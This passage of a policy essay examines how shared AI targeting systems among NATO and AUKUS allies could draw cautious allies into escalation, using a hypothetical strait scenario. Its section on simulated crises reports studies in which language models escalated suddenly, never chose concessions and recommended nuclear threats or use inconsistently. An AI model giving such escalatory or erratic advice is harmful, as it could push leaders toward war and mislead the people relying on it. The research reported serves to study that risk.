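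ECFR argues that the choice of standard matters most, because whoever defines it will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. Its example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software for running drones from different manufacturers. The software is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages it, and developers at two European drone makers said they could not see substantial parts of the code.

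American control over software and data could also limit how allies' weapons are used in war. Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles that they had built themselves. According to ECFR, Ukraine could not at first fire them at targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data fell under American arms export rules and Washington had not given its approval. This control creates a form of Snyder's dilemma. It protects the United States against entrapment, since it can stop allies from using American technology to widen a war, but it also means that American support may fail the allies when they need it.

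ECFR proposes a cloud whose source code every participating government can read, with a multinational body to certify and distribute it. If Washington refuses, ECFR wants the European Union to build its own cloud with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine, and accepts that this would be expensive. NATO's leaders chose neither option in Ankara.

### AUKUS Pillar II: from trials to a first delivery date

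NATO bought a finished product and gave all its members access, while the three AUKUS members, Australia, Britain and the United States, are trying to develop AI together under Pillar II. The three have shared more sensitive material than most NATO members do, but mostly in trials.

In April 2023, the three AUKUS countries held their first joint AI trial at Upavon in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles operated as a swarm to find and track military vehicles. The teams exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. If a drone encounters a type of vehicle that its software cannot recognise, a partner with a model that can recognise it could send that model during the same flight. The trial demonstrated this on targets that the organisers had placed, which are much easier to find than an enemy who is hiding.

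The partners next developed common algorithms to process data from all three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that aircraft drop into the sea to listen for submarines. All three countries fly the P-8A, an American-built patrol aircraft that uses sonobuoys, and the partners tried the algorithms on an Australian one. Underwater recordings show how well a navy can hear, so they are the kind of raw data that Lin-Greenberg expected governments to hold back. Having only three partners helped, as did their shared aircraft and decades of intelligence cooperation.

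At Talisman Sabre 2025, a large military exercise in Australia, the partners tested whether they could operate each other's autonomous vehicles. Operators at a control centre in Australia directed Excalibur, an uncrewed British submarine in British waters, so the partners shared control as well as data. But Excalibur is an experimental vessel, and the test proved that the connection works without giving any of the three navies a new capability.

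The undersea vehicle project the governments announced in May 2026 is meant to go further, with delivery due to begin in 2027. It will be a better test of Pillar II than any of the trials, because sailors will be able to use what it delivers.

Critics, including many who support AUKUS, say that this has taken too long. Pillar II began with ambitions in eight fields, from quantum technology to hypersonic missiles, but had no dedicated budget. The governments reply that they first had to remove legal barriers. Until 2024, American companies needed a licence for most transfers of military technology to Australia and Britain, and approval could take months, even for software. Since September 2024, an exemption has removed the licence requirement for much of this trade, and Australia and Britain have loosened their own rules in return. The Australian government expected the exemption to cover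 more than 70 percent of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed such licences. The reform is a real achievement, but some of the most sensitive technologies remain excluded, and the legal barriers explain the delays before 2024 better than those since.

### Who risks being left out

In NATO, the countries most at risk are those that can log in to Maven but have little to connect to it. They can see the common picture at headquarters, but their own units may be too slow to act on it, and the allies with better software will do more of the fighting, as in Kosovo. France and Germany have the money and the engineers to build national systems, but if those systems arrive late or connect badly, they too could have only a minor role in an operation run on Maven.

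No AUKUS member is likely to be left out in this way, because each contributes to the projects and knows how the results work. But Australia and Britain still depend on the United States for much of the technology, and if it withheld its newest models, they would have to develop with older ones. Close allies outside the group may have the most to lose. Norway also flies the P-8A, and works with Britain and the United States to look for Russian submarines in the North Atlantic. Because it is not in AUKUS, it has no automatic right to the algorithms that the three partners developed for the aircraft.

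## Could a shared AI system draw an ally into escalation?

A country that connects to its partners' AI systems is less likely to be left out, but it may be drawn into a fight it did not choose. Oktenli, who makes this argument most directly, concedes that the risk is "not yet a live crisis". The argument therefore rests on reasoning about how these systems work, on the history of alliances and on a few experiments.

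### How it could happen

The argument has four steps:

1. AI leaves allies less time to consult. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* describes an American exercise in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship. The network sent another sensor to identify it, and software then picked the best platform to attack it and passed the target data to a nearby destroyer. Allies who receive such a warning must agree on a response before the target moves, and an adversary with similar tools can set the pace too.
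2. Allies trust AI to different degrees. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 percent of Japanese respondents said they trusted it, against 21 percent in Canada, 25 percent in the United States and 40 percent in Poland.
3. Allies have different authority thresholds, the conditions a country sets for permitting a use of force. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2021 to reject lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control. American policy permits them, subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment".
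4. A shared kill chain can act on the most permissive threshold. One ally's weapon hits what another ally's sensor has found, and the more cautious government learns afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules forbid.

Oktenli calls the result escalation through diffusion. The danger between allies is that nobody clearly made the decision, whereas the usual danger between enemies is that one side misreads the other's automated response as an attack. No rule determines in advance whether responsibility lies with the country that owned the weapon, the country that supplied the data or the commander who set up the network.

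### A launcher in the open for 90 seconds

Three hypothetical allies, A, B and C, are guarding a strait. A flies the drones, B owns a missile battery on the shore, and C has a warship. A requires a person to approve each strike. B lets its battery fire without approval at military targets inside an area whose boundaries all three have agreed on. C treats attacking any weapon that threatens its ship as self-defence, which needs no special permission.

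One night A's drone spots a missile launcher leaving a tunnel on the adversary's coast, inside the agreed area. The launcher will be in the open for 90 seconds, but the three governments need ten minutes to consult, so their answer would come too late.

Under B's rule, the battery fires after 40 seconds and destroys the launcher. C's ship is safer, but the adversary has lost soldiers on its own soil to a strike that all three allies contributed to. It may retaliate against any of them, for example by attacking the base in A that the drone came from. A's government must either defend a strike it never approved or disown it during a crisis, which B and C would see as desertion. If the target was actually a fuel truck, A would also share the blame for the mistake.

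Under A's rule, the strictest of the three, the system waits for approval and the launcher gets away. No strike takes place, so nobody is committed. But the launcher can still fire at C's ship later that night, and if it does, C will blame A. B will conclude that it cannot rely on a network that A can stall.

But A's rule requires a person to approve a strike, and that person could do so without a meeting. If A had given an officer on duty this power, the battery could have fired within the 90 seconds without breaking anyone's rules. If the launcher were already aiming at C's ship, C would not wait for A, because no government is likely to accept a shared system that stops it from defending its own sailors.

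### How well the argument holds up

Each ally still decides for itself whether to go to war. If B launches a missile, A doesn't have to fight, even under Article 5. But this freedom protects A less than it seems to, because the adversary decides where to retaliate. If it strikes A's base, A's government will find it much harder to stay out.

A stronger objection is that most current systems only advise. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, distinguish two ways AI could enter a decision to go to war: automated self-defence, in which a machine could start the fighting by itself, and decision support, in which people make the final decision. NATO's Maven is decision support, but Oktenli's argument is mainly about autonomous weapons.

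But advice can also come too fast for people to weigh it. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which plans the alliance's future forces, is promoting a system that would cut the time from information to decision by more than half. It could reduce 10,000 potential targets to a list of 1,000, with human judgment as the "ultimate authority". Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, wants NATO to be able to carry out hundreds of strikes a day. Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal who works for Oracle, which sells cloud software, but other officers also want to move faster. At 300 strikes a day, there would be one every 4.8 minutes. Allies who need ten minutes to consult could not discuss each strike, and would have to approve whole categories of targets instead.

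People also need time to catch the software's mistakes. An officer with a few seconds for each target will mostly be trusting the list. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that AI tends to fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia. They also conclude that commanders must still use their own judgment, because more data cannot remove all uncertainty about an enemy's next move.

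NATO's targeting doctrine is a further safeguard because it divides the process into phases with points at which a commander decides. Oktenli answers that autonomous weapons are meant to act faster than this process allows. That is only partly right, because a commander who sets the area, hours and types of target beforehand has made a real decision, but has given up the chance to reconsider a particular strike. Losing that chance matters a great deal when the target is on the adversary's soil and the political situation has changed since the commander set those limits, though it matters little when the target is a drone over the sea.

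Allies already sometimes shoot first and consult later. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Polish jets took off within minutes, guided by combined data from national radar and allied sensors. Dutch fighters, a NATO radar plane and Belgian tankers supported them. According to a university essay by Lauterbach (2026), Poland called for formal consultations under Article 4 within eleven hours, after the shooting was over. This caused little fear of entrapment because the drones were over allied territory and everyone wanted them gone. The launcher in the example is a harder case because A, B and C do not agree that it is worth a fight.

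The evidence on trust is the weakest part of the argument. The survey asked the public about AI in general, rather than asking officers about a system they had trained on. Distrust would also tend to make an ally hold back, so it adds to the danger only if the system can act without that ally's consent. Faster targeting does not automatically lead to nuclear war either. The Atlantic Council argues that using AI offensively does not, on its own, raise or lower the nuclear threshold.

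### Have allies dragged each other into wars before?

Nearly all the historical evidence is about the United States. Priebe and colleagues reviewed existing research for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and reported that scholars had identified no American war caused by an emboldened ally. Requiring an emboldened ally is a strict test of entrapment. They did find that entanglement contributed to American involvement in the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya and in two Taiwan Strait crises that stopped short of war. In these cases, Washington was protecting its reputation or had come to treat an ally's interests as its own. Entanglement was never the only cause, and they called for more research on how common it is.

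Writing in War on the Rocks, Beckley is even more sceptical. Beckley counts only five apparent cases of entanglement over 65 years in which the United States had more than 60 formal allies: Vietnam, Bosnia, Kosovo, and the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96. All five had other important causes, and alliances restrained Washington in many other cases. Only Vietnam and the Taiwan Strait also appear on RAND's list, so the count depends heavily on who is judging.

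Other scholars think that allies do entrap the United States. The most important case came after RAND's review. Jan (2026), in *A Blank Check for Israel and the War with Iran*, argues that Israel drew Washington into the war that began on 28 February. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had known that Israel would act and that this would lead to an attack on American forces. In Jan's view, unconditional support had already given Israel control of the agenda, so it did not have to manipulate anyone. Yet Jan also describes a US government that had bombed Iran the previous June and had its own plans for who should rule there afterwards, so the United States was also fighting for its own aims.

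The Strategist adds the older example of 1958, when the United States sent 1,700 Marines to Lebanon at the Lebanese president's request, more out of concern that inaction might embolden adversaries than for Lebanon's sake. That is closer to entanglement than to entrapment by a reckless ally. Both cases show that governments can feel compelled to act even when no treaty obliges them to. The United States has no mutual defence treaty with Israel, just as AUKUS has no defence clause.

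Some critics of the strict test argue that allies entrap the United States more subtly, by shaping how it sees a threat. Shared AI could make this easier. If the country nearest the adversary supplies most of the sensor data, that data would shape much of what its partners' software classifies as normal or suspicious. This is speculative, but it could happen without autonomous weapons.

In a doctoral thesis on bilateral defence pacts since the Second World War, Leppo found that deeper alliances went with a higher likelihood of conflict. This statistical link does not settle the dispute, because either close military integration may embolden allies or countries that expect a war may integrate more closely.

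The American record should not reassure smaller allies much, because the United States can usually refuse to join a war, while weaker countries have fewer ways out. Peh and colleagues describe three methods that weaker allies use to restrain a strong one: private consultation, appeals to other countries and direct talks with the adversary. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed Washington to make Nationalist forces withdraw from the disputed islands. South Korea used these methods during three crises between the United States and North Korea. This diplomacy takes far longer than 90 seconds, so a small ally on a fast shared network could lose the main protection it has had in the past.

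### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether AI advice might push leaders towards escalation. The best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, put five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of invented countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the set-up, in which the models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war, over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden escalation. Those models are now obsolete, but the concern remains with newer ones.

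Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Its finding on deadlines is the most relevant to shared kill chains. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a time limit. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Only 12 games had deadlines, and they also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole increase. Some scenarios put an alliance's credibility at stake, but no ally took part.

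The advice is also inconsistent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for one model to 23 percent for another. The share also varied with the country the model was advising. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched only 43 percent of the time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which the benchmark paper cites, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Two allies could therefore ask the same model about the same crisis and get opposite advice.

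*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports games in which pairs of models repeatedly decided whether to attack each other. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, 81.3 percent of games with a third player, and 42.5 percent of games in which two players could exchange messages. The lower rate with messages suggests that even non-binding talk helps, which is a reason to protect the time for consultation. But the third player was another potential enemy, and Chupilkin leaves alliance commitments to future work.

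Few of the experiments deal with allies. Jensen and colleagues left current alliances out of their scenarios so that they could swap countries in and out. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) has questions about alliances, but they are about whether a country should balance against a rising power, for example by joining one. The closest is Adl and Williams's *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, Canada, NATO and Russia in a dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. This tests whether a strong ally can bully a weak one, not whether one ally can pull another into a war. None of these experiments had allies with different rules share a system and decide together on a strike.

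### What allies could do about it

Oktenli proposes that each country, before joining a shared system, declare its authority threshold in a form that software can read. In the example, A, B and C would then have discovered their disagreement before the launcher appeared. Oktenli's related article in Global Security Review, *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), suggests publishing the thresholds. That seems unwise. The same article warns that adversaries will look for provocations that would trigger a response from one ally's systems but not another's, and published thresholds would make those provocations easier to find. Allies can share their thresholds on a classified network instead.

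Oktenli would also have the system apply the strictest declared threshold by default. This would give A real protection against entrapment, but it would also give the most cautious member a veto over everyone's fastest weapons. B and C would be tempted to keep those weapons off the shared network, and NATO could not easily stop them. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* points out that members differ in their ethics and in how they judge threats, so they would also find it hard to agree on a common default. The default would be easier to accept if it covered only strikes that use another ally's data or weapons, with an exception for immediate self-defence.

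Logs that record which threshold the system applied would help establish responsibility afterwards, but they would not undo the loss of the launcher or stop the adversary from attacking A's base. The Global Security Review article proposes a common procedure for halting any ally's system. This would be more useful during a crisis because it could prevent a second strike, though it would probably come too late to stop the first.

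A right to opt out lets a government limit its part in an operation without leaving the alliance. Norway did this in 2011, when it scaled back its role in NATO's Libya campaign through ministerial consultations. With a shared kill chain, an ally that opts out can lose its place. If A withdraws its drone data from strikes, B's battery loses its view of the coast. B will then buy its own drones or get the data from C, and B and C will plan the next operation without A. A has escaped entrapment, but it no longer sees the shared picture or has a say in what B attacks, and the adversary may still regard it as B's ally. The right is more useful if A announces its limits early and offers something else, such as air defence or tankers, so that its partners can plan around the gap and still need A.

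The most direct way to deal with the lack of time is to agree in advance who has authority to act, and NATO has done this before. In the 1970s, Warsaw Pact modernisation cut the time NATO expected to have for deliberation from a week to four days. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improving its communications and holding more alert and mobilisation exercises. Later it considered letting lower-level commanders fire at incoming missiles without waiting for headquarters. In both cases the powers were defensive, so the allies largely agreed on what they wanted. Lin-Greenberg warns that junior commanders with such powers may use force in ways their governments did not intend, and that an enemy can try to trick them.

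For A, B and C, a workable version would put an officer from A on duty with authority to approve strikes only on launchers preparing to fire. Strikes on other targets on the adversary's soil would wait for the governments to decide, even if some targets escaped. A would keep its rule that a person approves each strike, and B and C would get an answer in time to protect the ship.

Joint exercises can show whether such an arrangement works. If A's officer takes four minutes to approve a strike in an exercise, the plan fails against a launcher exposed for 90 seconds. The allies can then give the officer better information, narrow the list of targets or accept that some launchers will escape.
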